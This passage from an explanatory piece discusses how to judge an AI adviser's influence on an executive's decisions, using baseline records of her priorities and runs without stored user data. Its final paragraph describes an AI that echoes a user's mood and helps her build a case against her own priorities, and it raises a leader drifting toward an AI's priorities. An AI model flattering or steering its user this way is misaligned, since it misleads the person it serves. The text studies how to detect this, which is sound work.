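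A longer list can still leave out combinations and conditions. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, models chose it in 19% of responses about escalation and 39% of the other responses. On arms control, every response that chose it proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The executive may similarly prefer to keep the plant open for a year if the union accepts shorter hours. Raters can score that plan only if she, her staff or the AI has thought of it.

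### An adviser fitted closely to the leader

An AI with years of the executive's messages and decisions to draw on may come to recommend exactly what her priorities favour. If her weights and the AI's are both 50, 30 and 20, none of the 40 decisions is informative. Her choices would look the same whether the AI serves her perfectly, she has gradually adopted its priorities, or each has moved toward the other.

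The best remedy is a record of her priorities from before she started using the AI. If that record already gave jobs 50 points, the AI probably adapted to her. If it gave them 80, her priorities have changed, and researchers can look for a reason, such as new facts or a new board. Researchers can also run the AI without its stored information about her, to see which priorities its advice would reflect for a leader it had no information about. These are the priorities to watch for in decisions unlike any she has made before, where the AI has little relevant information about her.

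Advice fitted closely to a leader can also go wrong when the AI follows her mood instead of her priorities. Suppose she arrives after a bad quarter leaning toward closing the plant, although her own weights favour refitting it. An AI that mostly echoes its users would help her build the case for closure. Her choice would then go against her priorities, even though the AI's own priorities had played no part in it. Recording her first leaning separately from her priorities reveals such cases, and an adviser with both records could point out the conflict before she decided.
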